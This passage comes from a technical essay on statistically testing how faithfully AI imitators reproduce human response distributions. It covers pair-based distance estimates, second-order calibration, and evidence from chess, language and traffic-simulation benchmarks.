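It is unbiased, which means that its average over possible pairs of responses is exactly d²(x), whatever the two distributions are.

For the faulty refund imitator, which gives a refund with probability 0.2 in every conversation, the last term is 0.2² + 0.8² = 0.68. After a fault report, both human replies are refunds, so the estimate is 1 − 0.2 − 0.2 + 0.68 = 1.28. In other conversations it is 1 − 0.8 − 0.8 + 0.68 = 0.08. Fault reports make up 20% of conversations, so the average is 0.32. The nearest-neighbour test in the previous section also averaged 0.32, but only if its similarity measure separated the fault reports, whereas repeated responses give this average even if the tester does not know that faults matter.

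The estimate for a single context is very noisy. If the person and the imitator both toss a fair coin, the estimate is 0.5 when the person's two responses match and −0.5 when they don't. The two values average to zero, the correct distance, but neither is close to it. Averaging over many contexts gives the tester an unbiased estimate of the average squared distance, even with only two responses in each. With more than two responses per context, the tester can average over all the pairs.

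For yes-or-no responses, coded as one and zero, the formula is simpler. If q is the imitator's probability of yes, the estimate equals 2(y₁ − q)(y₂ − q). When q is too low in some context, both differences are positive on average, and when it is too high, both are negative on average. The product is positive on average in either case, so errors in different contexts cannot cancel.

### Why one response cannot supply the first term

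A tester who estimates Σ P(y|x)² from a single yes-or-no response must report some number a after a yes and b after a no. If the person says yes with probability p, the average report is pa + (1 − p)b, which is a straight line in p. The true value is p² + (1 − p)², which is 1 at p = 0 and p = 1 but ½ at p = ½. A straight line that equals 1 at both ends also equals 1 in the middle, so no choice of a and b gives the correct average for every person.

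Single responses do supply the other two terms, which is enough to compare two imitators because the missing term is the same for both and cancels. But they do not show how far the better imitator still is from the person. *Experts Don't Cheat* (Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues, 2024) explains that the usual training scores measure improvement, but developers generally do not know what score a perfect model would get.

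### Similar replies instead of identical ones

Exact matching fails for free text. Suppose the worker always refuses a refund and the imitator always grants one, each choosing among a million equally likely phrasings. The two distributions have no reply in common, but the squared distance between them is only two millionths. Two human replies would also hardly ever match each other, so the estimate would almost always be close to zero.

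A kernel ℓ on the replies solves this problem. Let z and z′ be independent replies from the imitator in the same context, and let E stand for the average over them. The estimate becomes

ℓ(y₁,y₂) − E ℓ(y₁,z) − E ℓ(y₂,z) + E ℓ(z,z′).

Its average is the squared MMD between the human and imitated replies in that one context. If ℓ is one for identical replies and zero otherwise, this is the earlier formula. Suppose instead that ℓ is one when both replies grant a refund or both refuse it, and zero otherwise. Then the estimate for a worker who always refuses and an imitator that always grants is 1 − 0 − 0 + 1 = 2, however they phrase their replies.

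The tester no longer needs to measure similarity between contexts, as the pooled and nearest-neighbour tests both required, but the measure of similarity between replies still matters. An embedding that puts "I have closed your account" close to "I have not closed your account" would hide an important error. This problem is easier to fix for replies than for contexts, because a tester can usually list the actions that matter, such as refunds and deletions, but not every detail of a conversation that might influence those actions.

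### Training a model on pairs of responses

Johnson and colleagues use repeated responses to train a model to estimate its own error. Each training example contains a context and two independent human responses. The model predicts the first response from the context, giving Q(y₁|x), and then predicts the second from the context and the first response, giving Q(y₂|y₁,x).

If the model has learned the person's true probabilities, seeing the first response does not improve its prediction of the second, because the two are independent given the context. If the model fails to distinguish contexts in which the person behaves differently, the first response can help it predict the second by hinting at which kind of context this is. Johnson and colleagues compare this to a student peeking at someone else's answer, which helps only if the student doesn't already know the material.

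Johnson and colleagues consider groups of contexts that the model does not distinguish. An ordinary calibrated model gives the average of the true probabilities within each group. A second-order calibrated model also gives their variances and covariances. Johnson and colleagues prove that second-order calibration is equivalent to ordinary calibration on pairs of responses, with a one-to-one correspondence between calibrated predictors of pairs and second-order calibrated predictors.

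The variance formula shows why. Within a group, the probability that both responses are y is the average of P(y|x)². A calibrated pair model gives this probability as Q(y|x)·Q(y|y,x), where Q(y|y,x) is its forecast that the second response will be y after seeing that the first was y. Subtracting the square of the average probability leaves the variance:

V(y|x) = Q(y|x)·(Q(y|y,x) − Q(y|x)).

For the equal mixture of 90% and 10% coins in the calibration section, the model gives heads a probability of 0.50. Two tosses of the same coin both land heads with probability ½ × 0.81 + ½ × 0.01 = 0.41. After one head, the forecast for the second toss therefore rises to 0.41/0.50 = 0.82. The variance of the coins' probabilities of heads is 0.50 × (0.82 − 0.50) = 0.16, which is the full grouping loss rather than a lower bound. If all the coins are fair, the forecast stays at 0.50 and the variance is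 zero.

For a calibrated pair model, V is the average squared error of Q(y|x) within the group. By Chebyshev's inequality, the error exceeds √(V/β) in at most a fraction β of the group's contexts. If V is 0.0001 and β is 0.05, the model's probability is within 4.5 percentage points of the true one in at least 95% of them.

### Responses the person would never give

Using a quantilizer requires knowing whether the person would ever take an action, and V alone is not enough to determine this. Johnson and colleagues therefore also use the ratio C = Q(y|x)/Q(y|y,x). They prove that if the pair model is calibrated, the fraction of contexts in a group where the person would never give response y is at most 1 − C.

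The hidden-rule argument in the first section ends with two workers. The first always deletes the account in 1 out of 10,000 contexts and never in the rest, while the second deletes it with a probability of 1 in 10,000 in every context. A model that cannot tell the contexts apart starts with the same forecast of 0.0001 for both workers. After seeing one deletion, a calibrated pair model raises its forecast of another deletion in the same context to 1 for the first worker but keeps it at 0.0001 for the second, so C is 0.0001 for the first worker and 1 for the second. In a million contexts with two responses each, the first worker would produce about 100 double deletions and the second would probably produce none.

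The guarantee for responses chosen by an algorithm holds only if the algorithm uses the context solely through the pair model's predictions. Ordinary sampling meets this condition, but a quantilizer might not, because its value estimate can depend on details that the imitator doesn't use. If the value estimate favours deletion mainly in conversations where the worker would never delete, harmful deletions can be more common than 1 − C suggests.

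### Experiments with photographs, digits and a frozen lake

Johnson and colleagues tested pair prediction on CIFAR-10H, a set of 10,000 small photographs. At least 50 people sorted each photograph into one of ten classes, such as cat or truck. The task was to predict the share of people who chose each class. The researchers trained the models first on 50,000 other photographs with three labels each, then on half of CIFAR-10H, and tested them on the other half. The competing methods received the same two labels per photograph at each training step, but as separate examples.

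A harder version of the task split each class into three with random proportions, which made the labels less predictable, and scrambled the centre of every photograph in a fixed way. The table compares each method's estimate of its own squared error with its actual squared error, both summed over classes. SNGP is a type of network designed to respond to how far apart its inputs are.

| Method | Original: predicted | Original: actual | Harder: predicted | Harder: actual |
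|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair prediction, SNGP network | 0.054 | 0.052 | 0.153 | 0.150 |
| Pair prediction, ordinary network | 0.052 | 0.068 | 0.134 | 0.154 |
| Disagreement among eight networks | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.014 | 0.148 |
| One network, treating all variation as its own error | 0.142 | 0.065 | 0.682 | 0.161 |

The eight networks disagreed no more on the harder task, although their error nearly tripled. They probably missed the same patterns, so their agreement was a poor guide to their accuracy. Pair prediction came much closer to the actual error in both versions. With the SNGP network, it identified the original class 94.9% of the time, as often as the eight networks combined. The experiment did not test whether one label on twice as many photographs would have produced a better model.

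The synthetic-language experiment used requests such as "Tell me about digit 24 of π". The answers were true statements in random wording, such as a statement that the digit is even or an explanation of how to spell it. Early digits appeared more often in training, so a small language model learned them better. Johnson and colleagues then drew 120 answers from the model for each of the first 3,000 digits and checked whether each answer was true.

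The model had not learned digit 2,506. It gave "That's spelled S E V E N" a probability of about 0.2%, which rose to 2.4% after it saw the same answer once, so C was 0.09. For digit 236, which it had learned, the probability of "That's eight" stayed between 5% and 6%. That probability was low only because there are many ways to phrase the answer. Across all samples, the share of false answers was usually slightly below 1 − C, as the theory predicts. For a given share of false answers, filtering by C kept more answers than filtering by probability or by how often samples agreed in meaning.

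A few malformed answers had values of C in the thousands, which is impossible for a calibrated model. Johnson and colleagues therefore discarded answers with C far above or below 1. Calibrating a model over all possible pairs of texts is hard even in this simple language, and it would be harder for real conversations.

The gridworld experiment is the closest to imitation of actions. An agent has to reach a goal on the far side of a frozen lake, and one of nine patches of ice is unsafe. The experts know which patch is unsafe and avoid it, but the imitator sees the patch's location only half of the time. A plain imitator that cannot see the location crosses the lake anyway, because the experts often do. Johnson and colleagues trained on pairs of expert routes with the same unsafe patch and rejected any sampled route whose C differed from 1 by more than 0.05. When the location was hidden, this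 left only routes around the lake. They present the result as a proof of concept and show example routes, but do not report an accident rate.

The experiment worked because both experts in a pair faced the same unsafe patch. If the patch had moved between the two demonstrations, the difference between their routes would have looked like random choice. How a tester collects repeats therefore determines what counts as the context. If two workers both see a customer's account history and the imitator doesn't, pair prediction counts the history's effect as a gap in the imitator's knowledge. If the workers see only the transcript, the history doesn't affect their replies.

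### How pairs escape Barber's limit

Barber's limit on intervals from single responses, described in the first section, rests on a more general result. When contexts never repeat, any valid 90% interval for the true probability in a new context must also contain the person's response there, coded as 0 or 1, at least 90% of the time. This is because the data can never rule out a hidden rule that determines each response, which would make the true probability in the new context 0 or 1.

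For less common actions, the interval can be shorter, but not relative to the action's probability. If the true probability is 2% in every context, Barber's formula gives an average length of at least 0.1, which is five times the probability.

Johnson and colleagues avoid the limit by collecting two yes-or-no responses in each of a separate set of contexts. Their method takes any imitator, with probability q of a yes, and any estimate V of its squared error:

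1. In each context, calculate (y₁ − q)(y₂ − q)/max(V, ε), where ε is a small positive number that keeps the denominator away from zero.
2. Average the results. This estimates how large the actual squared error is relative to the claimed one.
3. Calculate an upper confidence limit γ for that average.
4. Report the interval q ± √(γ·max(V, ε)/β). If the confidence limit holds, the interval contains the true probability in at least a fraction 1 − β of new contexts.

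The guarantee requires neither smooth behaviour nor a calibrated imitator. Suppose q is 0.5 everywhere, the imitator is faithful, and the tester uses the same V in every context. With a million pairs, the upper limit on the average squared error would typically be about 0.0004. With β = 0.1, the interval then extends about 6 percentage points on either side of 0.5. With single responses, its average length could not fall below 90 points. However, the length shrinks only with the fourth root of the number of pairs, so halving it takes 16 times as many pairs. The interval may also be wrong in up to 10% of contexts, and the method does not identify which ones.

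Some contexts, such as chess openings or one-line requests for a new password, repeat without any effort by the tester. Lee and Barber (2021) study such data in *Distribution-free inference for regression*. With n records spread evenly over M possible contexts, about n²/(2M) pairs of records share a context. If M is much larger than n², almost no pairs do, and the intervals cannot shrink. If M is much smaller than n², the shortest possible length is proportional to M^(1/4)/n^(1/2), so it again shrinks in inverse proportion to the fourth root of the number of pairs.

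A dataset can therefore contain useful repeats even if most possible contexts never appear in it. With a million records and a hundred million equally likely contexts, about 5,000 pairs of records would share a context. With the 10⁶⁰ possible twenty-word messages from the first section, all equally likely, no pairs would. Some real messages are much more common than others, so Lee and Barber count only the contexts needed to cover most of the probability, but long conversations would still hardly ever repeat.

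### What more than two responses add

Two responses per context reveal the average and variance of the true probabilities in a group, but many different groups share the same average and variance. For example, the 90/10 coins have the same average (0.5) and variance (0.16) as a mixture in which 32% of coins always land heads, 32% always land tails and 36% are fair. In both groups, two tosses of a coin both land heads 41% of the time. But 32% of the coins in the mixture never land heads, so the error of a quantilizer that favours heads is unlimited for the mixture and limited for the 90/10 coins, which all sometimes land heads.

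Three tosses per coin do not separate these two cases either, but four do. All four tosses match for 65.6% of the 90/10 coins and for 68.5% of the coins in the mixture. A tester would need about 3,000 coins to detect this difference reliably.

Ahdritz and colleagues extend second-order calibration to any number of responses. Their models predict a mixture of distributions, such as "half 90% coins and half 10% coins". A model is higher-order calibrated if the predicted mixture matches the true distributions across the group of contexts that receive that prediction. On average over each group, the model then correctly separates the randomness of people's responses from its own failure to distinguish contexts, but it does not show which context has which distribution.

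The tester collects k responses per context and checks that the model correctly predicts how often each combination occurs. Ahdritz and colleagues call this k-th-order calibration, and it approaches the full version as k grows. If ε is the error with k responses and m is the number of possible responses, the error of the full mixture is at most ε + m/(2√k). For yes-or-no responses, the second term is 0.1 when k = 100. Smaller values of k are also useful, because k yes-or-no responses per context determine the first k moments of the mixture (the averages of p, p² and so on up to pᵏ). Two responses are enough to determine the average of 4p(1 − p), a common measure of randomness.

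A developer can also add this to an existing imitator without retraining it. The developer groups contexts by the imitator's prediction. Each context has responses from k people, and the group's predicted mixture is the collection of response shares from its contexts. On CIFAR-10H, Ahdritz and colleagues used half of the photographs for this step and tested on the rest. Their estimates of how much people disagree became more accurate as k increased, and going beyond k = 2 clearly helped.

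The number of contexts to collect per group depends on how many combinations k responses can form, which is at most mᵏ. For yes-or-no responses the order doesn't matter, so there are only k + 1 combinations. The table uses Ahdritz and colleagues' formula to show how many contexts per group are enough for an error of 0.1 with 95% confidence.

| Possible responses | Responses per context | Combinations | Sufficient contexts per group |
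|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 3 | about 1,000 |
| 2 | 10 | 11 | about 2,100 |
| 10 | 2 | 55 | about 8,200 |
| 10 | 5 | 2,002 | about 280,000 |
| 10 | 10 | 92,378 | about 13 million |

These numbers are upper bounds, so a tester might need fewer. The method is still impractical for whole replies, which have far more than ten possible values. It is more realistic for one class of actions at a time, such as whether the worker deletes the account.

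### New contexts or more repeats

Human responses cost money, so a tester with a fixed budget has to choose between more contexts and more responses in each. Suppose the imitator assigns a probability of one half to yes and one half to no in every context. These probabilities are right in 99% of contexts, but in the other 1% the person follows a hidden rule and always gives the same answer. The tester can afford 10,000 responses and raises an alarm, at the 5% level, if the responses all agree in too many contexts.

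| Responses per context | Contexts | Complete agreement expected from a faithful imitator | Probability of detecting the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 5% |
| 2 | 5,000 | 2,500 | 17% |
| 5 | 2,000 | 125 | about 50% |
| 10 | 1,000 | 2 | 99% |
| 20 | 500 | 0.001 | 99% |
| 100 | 100 | almost none | 63% |

With two responses per context, the hidden rule adds about 25 agreements to the expected 2,500, which is less than the usual chance variation of 35. With 100 responses per context, a single context that follows the rule would be obvious, but there is a 37% chance that the tester's sample contains no such context. The best number of responses per context depends on how the imitator's errors are spread across contexts. If it is slightly wrong in every context, the tester can't miss the bad ones, so more repeats help. Going from two responses per context to ten, with the same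 total number of responses, then cuts the standard error of the estimated squared distance to a third.

If the tester only wants an overall average, such as the refund rate, one response per context is best, because a repeat adds less information than a response to a new context. This may explain why studies of human ratings reach different conclusions. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024), which studied evaluations that rank several systems, found that rating each document once gave consistently more stable results than rating half as many documents twice. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) used seven datasets to simulate comparisons between two AI models and found that, for the same budget, collecting as many as 100 responses per item can make the results more reproducible.

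*Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) found that the best number of responses per item depends on the measure. On two datasets, measures sensitive to the whole distribution of responses reached statistical significance with only 1,000 responses in total, but they needed 40 to 100 per item. That leaves 10 to 25 items, far too few to represent the conversations at a help desk. All three studies compare AI systems with each other and do not test an imitator against the people it imitates. Ahdritz and colleagues list the trade-off between repeats and new contexts as an open theoretical question.

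A company that already has a million logged conversations can use those single responses, which cost nothing extra, for pooled tests and calibration checks, then pay for repeats only in the contexts where an error would matter most. It can also use the logs to choose those contexts without causing false alarms, as long as the test uses only the new responses.

The tester can also choose contexts that are rare in the logs, such as the arguments about compensation from the calibration section. They could run the quantilizer in simulated conversations, stop when such an argument begins, and ask several workers how they would reply. Five hundred such conversations with 20 replies each would provide 10,000 human responses in the situations that the quantilizer makes common.

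## Do repeated human answers come from one stable distribution?

The estimates in the previous section treat two answers to the same context as independent draws from one distribution. A tester can get the second answer by asking another person, asking the same person again, or searching old records for contexts that recurred. These methods fail in different ways and do not all estimate the same distribution.

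Answers from different people estimate the distribution of a population. Suppose half the workers at a large help desk always give a refund when a parcel arrives a day late, and the other half never do. An imitator that learned from everyone's records, without names, should give a refund half the time. If two randomly chosen workers answer each message, their answers match half the time and the estimated squared distance averages zero. If one worker answers twice, the answers always match, so the estimate is 0.5 in every context and the tester wrongly rejects a faithful imitator of the team.

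An imitator of one generous worker should always give a refund. It passes if that worker answers twice, but if random colleagues answer instead, its estimated squared distance averages 0.5. The tester therefore has to collect repeated answers from the person or population that the developer wants to imitate.

This choice also affects what a quantilizer's cost bound means. Suppose one worker in a hundred would delete a rude customer's account out of spite. A faithful imitator of the team gives this deletion a 1% probability, and with q = 0.01 the quantilizer could delete such accounts every time. The bound still holds, but it is relative to a team that includes the spiteful worker.

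Even when answers are independent within each context, the results can be misleading if the same people answer in every context. If the same two workers answer all 1,000 messages about late parcels, their answers match either every time or never. The average estimate is then 0.5 or −0.5, and the 1,000 messages give no more information than one would. Drawing new workers for each message avoids this.

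### Forty people complete the same sentence

The Provo Corpus, a collection of 55 short English passages, has unusually many human answers per context. Its creators cut the passages off after each word, which gave 2,687 openings, and asked about 40 people per opening to guess the next word. In *Predict the Next Word*, Ilia and Aziz (2024) used these answers to test language models one context at a time.

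They measured total variation distance, the amount of probability that has to move to turn one distribution into the other. As a baseline, they split the people who answered each opening into two groups and measured the distance between the groups.

| Compared with human answers | Average distance |
|---|---|
| Another group of people | 0.42 |
| BLOOM, 176 billion parameters | 0.61 |
| GPT-2 | 0.64 |
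| GPT-2, trained further on similar passages | 0.66 |
| ChatGPT, asked 40 separate times | 0.76 |
| ChatGPT, asked once for 40 words | 0.82 |

These models date from 2019 to 2022, so the results are no guide to current ones. The results do show that a model can appear well calibrated while being far from people in individual contexts. GPT-2's expected calibration error for the top word was 0.02, compared with 0.14 for the human answers, so GPT-2 was better calibrated than people by this measure. Ilia and Aziz advise against using the measure for this purpose.

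The human baseline of 0.42 could arise even if both groups of people had the same habits. If everyone drew from the same ten equally likely words, two groups of 20 people would still differ by about 0.37 on average by chance. In that example, a faithful model with 1,000 samples, compared with all 40 people, would average about 0.19, because larger samples are less noisy. A faithful model should therefore score well below the human baseline, so GPT-2 was further from fidelity than the gap between 0.64 and 0.42 suggests.

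Ilia and Aziz found that GPT-2 did worst in openings that people completed in many different ways. Part of this pattern would appear by chance even for a faithful model. The chance distance between two groups of 20 is 0.37 when ten words are equally likely, but 0.13 when only two are. The squared distance in the previous section avoids this problem because its estimate averages zero for a faithful model, however varied the answers are.

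Ilia and Aziz assume that all answers to an opening come from one distribution, but acknowledge that they cannot easily check this because the participants may have had different backgrounds. These differences are harmless if the model is meant to imitate a population and the participants are a random sample of it. A randomly chosen person's answer then follows the population's distribution, even if each person would always repeat their own answer. The assumption fails if the participants differ systematically from the people the model is meant to imitate.

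### Training on all forty answers

Models usually see one continuation of each context during training. In *Learning to vary*, Groot, Lacunes and Ilia (2025) tested whether training on several would help. They trained GPT-2 and Mistral-7B, a larger instruction-following model, on the human answers to most of the Provo passages and tested them on the rest.

| Training on Provo | GPT-2 | Mistral-7B |
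|---|---|---|
| None | 0.607 | 0.812 |
| The word in the original passage | 0.612 | 0.805 |
| The most common human answer | 0.556 | 0.563 |
| All human answers | 0.550 | 0.499 |
| Two groups of people, for comparison | 0.443 | 0.443 |

Training on all the answers closed about 35% of GPT-2's gap to the human baseline and 85% of Mistral-7B's. These shares are too high because a faithful model would score below the baseline. In the example with ten equally likely words, 40 samples from a faithful model would differ from 40 human answers by about 0.26, compared with 0.37 between the two groups of 20 human answers.

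GPT-2 improved almost as much from the most common answer alone as from the full set, so most of its gain did not depend on the variation in people's answers. The full set mattered more for Mistral-7B. That model also became worse at questions with a single correct answer, which suggests that training on varied answers can make a model vary its answers even when only one is correct. In another GPT-2 experiment, 16 answers per opening were enough to improve the model substantially.

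### Translations, stories and conversations

People rarely write the same sentence twice, so comparing longer texts requires a measure of similarity. Giulianelli, Baan and colleagues (2023), in *What Comes Next?*, measured how much two texts differ in their words, grammar and meaning. For each input, they compared the average difference between human texts with the average difference between a model's own samples. They used four datasets:

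| Task | Inputs | Human texts per input |
|---|---|---|
| Translation from English to German | 500 | 10 |
| Simplifying a sentence | 2,000 | 10 |
| Writing a story from a prompt | 759 | 5 or more |
| Continuing a conversation | 1,028 | 5 |

The models varied too little in translation and simplification, and too much in stories and conversations. For example, ten translators rendered "reacted cautiously" in six ways, while all ten samples from the model used the same phrase. After someone in a conversation said they had to take a business call, all the people replied with brief agreement. The model mostly produced long statements, including a claim that the speaker didn't need a business call.

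The way people wrote the texts probably affected these results. The stories came from an online forum where writers could read one another's work before adding their own. One prompt asked everyone to set their stories in the same world, which is partly why the human stories were similar. Ten such stories are not independent draws, and they may differ less than independent stories would. The model's stories may therefore seem too varied partly because the human writers influenced one another.

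The conversations may have the opposite bias. Two or three people wrote the five replies to each conversation, so some people wrote several and could deliberately vary them. Their instructions also told them to avoid short, generic replies such as "Sure". Both probably made the human replies more varied than ordinary ones. If so, the model's excess variety was even larger than it appeared.

Giulianelli and colleagues also compared the models with a second group of people in every task except conversation, where five replies were too few to split. In the other tasks, the models were close to the human texts on these measures, but the second group was closer.

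### Asking the same person again

An imitator of one particular worker needs repeated answers from that worker, so it matters whether people's answers vary when nothing changes. Marina Agranov and Pietro Ortoleva tested this in *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization* (2017). Participants chose between gambles, and some questions appeared several times in a row. Most participants changed their answer at least once even though they knew about the repetitions in advance, and some paid to let a coin decide.

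This supports the idea that a person can have a real probability between zero and one for an action. It does not show that the answers are independent, since someone who deliberately varies their answers may choose the second because it differs from the first.

Edward Vul and Harold Pashler studied guesses instead of choices in *Measuring the Crowd Within* (2008). They asked people to estimate facts such as the percentage of the world's airports that are in the United States, then asked them to guess again without warning, either immediately or three weeks later. The average of the two guesses was more accurate than either guess alone, because the errors partly cancelled. The benefit was larger after three weeks, but a guess from another person would have helped even more. A person's answers therefore seem to become more independent with time, but not fully independent.

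The effect on a fidelity test is easy to calculate for yes-or-no answers. If p is the person's probability of yes and q the imitator's, the previous section's estimate, 2(y₁ − q)(y₂ − q), has the average

2(p − q)² + 2·Cov(y₁, y₂).

The first term is the true squared distance. The second is twice the covariance of the answers, which is positive if they match more often than independent answers would and negative if they match less often.

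1. Memory makes the covariance positive. Suppose p and q are both one half, but 30% of the time the worker remembers the first answer and repeats it. The covariance is 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.075, so the estimate averages 0.15. An imitator that was wrong by 27 percentage points in every context would get the same result.
2. Deliberate variety makes it negative. Suppose the worker always gives one yes and one no, in random order. The covariance is −0.25, and the estimate averages zero or less for every imitator. Even one that always says yes would pass.
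3. Practice can change p between the two answers. Suppose the worker's refund rate falls from 30% to 10% after some experience with the task, and the imitator predicts 20%. The average estimate is 2 × 0.1 × (−0.1) = −0.02, so the imitator again appears faithful although it was wrong both times.

Memory is the most serious of these problems because it can undo the main advantage of repetition. A worker who makes the first decision at random, then remembers and repeats it, gives the same answers as a worker with a fixed rule. The tester can wait longer before asking again, but the worker may change in the meantime. Changing the customer's name and order number makes the message harder to recognise, but the tester has to assume that these details don't affect the reply, which is the smoothness assumption again.

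### What test-retest agreement measures

Some studies that simulate individuals use people's consistency as a benchmark. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 people for two hours each and gave the transcripts to a language model, which answered survey questions in each person's place. The participants answered the survey twice, two weeks apart, and gave the same answer about 81% of the time. The model matched their answers about 69% of the time. Park and colleagues divide the second rate by the first and report that the model reproduced the participants' answers 85% as accurately as the participants did themselves.

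This correction is useful because no model should have to predict answers that people themselves change. But the participants' consistency is not an upper limit on a model's accuracy. Suppose someone answers yes with probability 0.8 and their two answers are independent. They agree with themselves 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time. An imitator that samples from the correct probabilities also matches them 68% of the time, but one that always answers yes matches them 80% of the time. Its score would be 80/68, or 118%, even though it never answers no, which the person does 20% of the time.

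A model can therefore have high agreement and still make large errors in the probabilities. A score of 85% also doesn't show whether the model is slightly wrong about most answers or badly wrong about a few.

### Chess positions that recur

Online chess provides naturally repeated positions, but mostly early in the game. *Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess* (McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues, 2022) divided the games of each frequent player it studied on Lichess, a free chess site, into a training set and a test set. Every board from the start of the test games had also occurred in the training games. After 20 turns, counting both players, fewer than 10% had, and after 30 turns only 0.02% had. *Mixture of Masters* (2026) found that 96.5% of the full move sequences in its collection of grandmaster games were unique by move 30.

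Chess sites record so many games that many boards recur. In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues (2020) collected more than a million boards that had each occurred more than ten times, nearly all from the beginning or end of a game. They trained neural networks to predict whether more than 10% of the players who faced a board had blundered, defined as choosing a move that reduced their chance of winning by at least 10 percentage points. The best network was right for 76.9% of boards, while guessing would be right for half.

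This test used repeats to check a prediction about single positions, but only against one threshold. The observed blunder rates were also noisy. If a board occurred 11 times and its true blunder rate was 15%, the observed rate would exceed 10% only about half the time.

### When the same board is a different context

Two players who face the same board may have very different amounts of time left. Dziwniel and Lu (2026), in *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess*, trained two nearly identical imitators, only one of which received the clock time as input. When players had less than 5% of their starting time left, they blundered in 11.6% of positions. The imitator with the clock blundered in 11.4% of these positions, and the one without it in 9.5%. When Dziwniel and Lu gave the imitator with the clock the same boards but a comfortable amount of time, its blunder rate fell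 to 9.0%.

A tester who pools all occurrences of a board therefore mixes several distributions. This is appropriate if the imitator cannot see the clock, because it should then match players' average behavior over the clock times they usually have in that position. That average is too careless when players have plenty of time and too careful when they don't, which is the pattern Dziwniel and Lu found. If the imitator sees the clock, the tester has to compare occurrences with similar clock times.

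The moves that led to a board can matter too. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) presents Maia-3, the latest Maia model for predicting human moves. Adding the seven previous boards to the current one improved its accuracy substantially, but adding earlier boards made no significant difference. *Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) uses only the current board, on the grounds that history has a small effect and leaving it out makes training much more efficient. Two games that reach the same board by different moves can therefore be repeats of one context for Maia-2 but different contexts for Maia-3.

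### Who made the move, and when

The Maia models mostly predict what players with a given rating will do, so they imitate populations. McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues adapted an early version to 400 individual players. For players with 40,000 recorded games, the personal models predicted 58.0% of moves, compared with 52.8% for the best population model. For players with only 1,000 games, the personal models did worse than the population model, probably because they had too little data.

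Given 100 games by one of the 400 players, the personal models could also identify the player 98% of the time, or 95% without the opening moves. Players with similar ratings clearly have different habits. A hundred moves by one player from the same board are therefore evidence about that player, and a tester who wants the population's distribution should count each player only once.

The population's choices change over time. *Cultural transmission of move choice in chess* (2023) tracked the popularity of moves in three opening positions and fitted a model to data from 1980 to 2019 in which a player's probability of choosing a move depends on how common the move is. If players copy popular moves, their choices are not independent, and data from different decades do not come from a single distribution. A tester can limit the change over time by using games from a short period that matches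 the imitator's training data.

Some of the recorded moves don't come from people. In *Matilda*, Carlson (2026) checked Lichess accounts and found that 76% to 98% of the records for players rated above 3000, depending on the dataset, came from declared chess programs or from accounts the site had flagged for breaking its rules. At ordinary club level, almost none did. An imitator of elite players could therefore fail a test because the "human" answers came from machines.

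### How chess imitators are tested

The Maia papers mainly report how often the model's most likely move matches the person's move. Maia-3 reaches 57.1% on a standard test set. Tang and colleagues note that no model could come close to 100%, because even the same player does not always make the same move in the same position. But nobody knows how much of the remaining 43% comes from this variation and how much from the model's errors, and almost every position in the test set occurs only once.

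Other measures use more of the predicted distribution. Tang and colleagues report perplexity, which is lower when the model gives higher probabilities to the moves people played. Maia-2 reduced it from 4.67 to 4.07, but like other training scores, perplexity does not show how far the model's probabilities still are from the players' own. *UniMaia* (2026) also reports the average probability given to the human move, which rewards a model for overstating the probability of the most common move. For a player who chooses one move 80% of the time and another 20% of the time, the correct probabilities score 0.68, while a model that gives the first move a probability of 100% scores 0.80.

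None of these measures compares the full distribution of human moves in a position with the model's. *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026) compares distributions, but it pools the changes on the board over many positions. The test sets also exclude many positions where a direct comparison would be possible. The standard set for Maia-3 leaves out the first ten moves of every game because models can memorise them, but most repeated positions occur in those moves.

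The data for a direct comparison exist. *Emergent Complexity in the Decision-Making Process of Chess Players* (2024) calculates the share of players who chose each move in recurring positions. *Comparing Typical Opening Move Choices Made by Humans and Chess Engines* compares these shares between humans and engines in 26 opening positions, although its engines were trying to win, not to imitate people. In one position, only one move in each database had been played in more than nine games, and the measured difference between humans and engines was the largest possible. Leaving out less common moves can exaggerate a difference this way, and it also removes the moves that matter most for a quantilizer.

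A tester could do the same for an imitator by choosing positions that many people have faced with similar ratings and clocks, and using one move per player. With 1,000 players, the observed share of each move would usually be within about three percentage points of its true probability. But most of these positions would be openings that many players know by heart, so a good result would be weak evidence of how well the imitator does in unfamiliar middlegame positions.

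## Do pooled scores hide errors in particular contexts?

Some chess positions recur often enough to compare human and imitated moves directly, but traffic scenes and long conversations almost never recur. Developers build imitators of drivers to test self-driving cars, and of users to test chatbots, and judge them mostly by scores that pool thousands of contexts with one human response each. Such a score may look good even if the imitator reacts wrongly when a crash is close or when a customer wants to refuse.

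### How the Waymo challenge scores simulated traffic

Waymo, a self-driving car company, runs a widely used benchmark for simulated traffic. Montali, Lambert and colleagues (2023), in *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge*, describe its rules. The context is 1.1 seconds of recorded traffic with a map, and the response is what up to 128 vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians do over the next 8 seconds. Each of the 44,920 test scenes has one recorded future. The scoring works as follows:

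1. The simulator continues each scene 32 times, giving every road user's position ten times a second.
2. The organizers calculate nine measures. Four describe motion (speed, acceleration and the same two quantities for turning), three describe other road users (distance to the nearest object, time to collision, and whether a collision happens), and two describe the road (distance to its edge and whether the road user leaves it).
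3. For each measure in each scene, they turn the values from the 32 futures into a histogram, which stands in for the simulator's probability distribution.
4. They look up the probability that the histogram gives to the recorded value at each moment, and take the geometric mean of these probabilities over time. The result is a likelihood between 0 and 1.
5. They average the likelihoods over measures and scenes, with double weight on collisions and road departures.

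Suppose the only measure is whether a car is stopped or moving. The car is stopped 25% of the time in the simulated futures and for 4 of the 8 seconds in the recorded future, so the likelihood is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.43. A simulator that copied the recorded future 32 times would get only 0.5, because its histogram would have 50% in each bin. The histogram pools all moments, as *SceneDiffuser* (2024) also explains, so it doesn't record when the car stopped.

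The table shows some results from 2023.

| Simulator | Collision | Distance to nearest object | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random movement | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.155 |
| Everyone keeps their speed and direction | 0.345 | 0.208 | 0.287 |
| Best entry (MVTE) | 0.893 | 0.383 | 0.645 |
| Copy of the recorded future | 1.000 | 0.485 | 0.722 |

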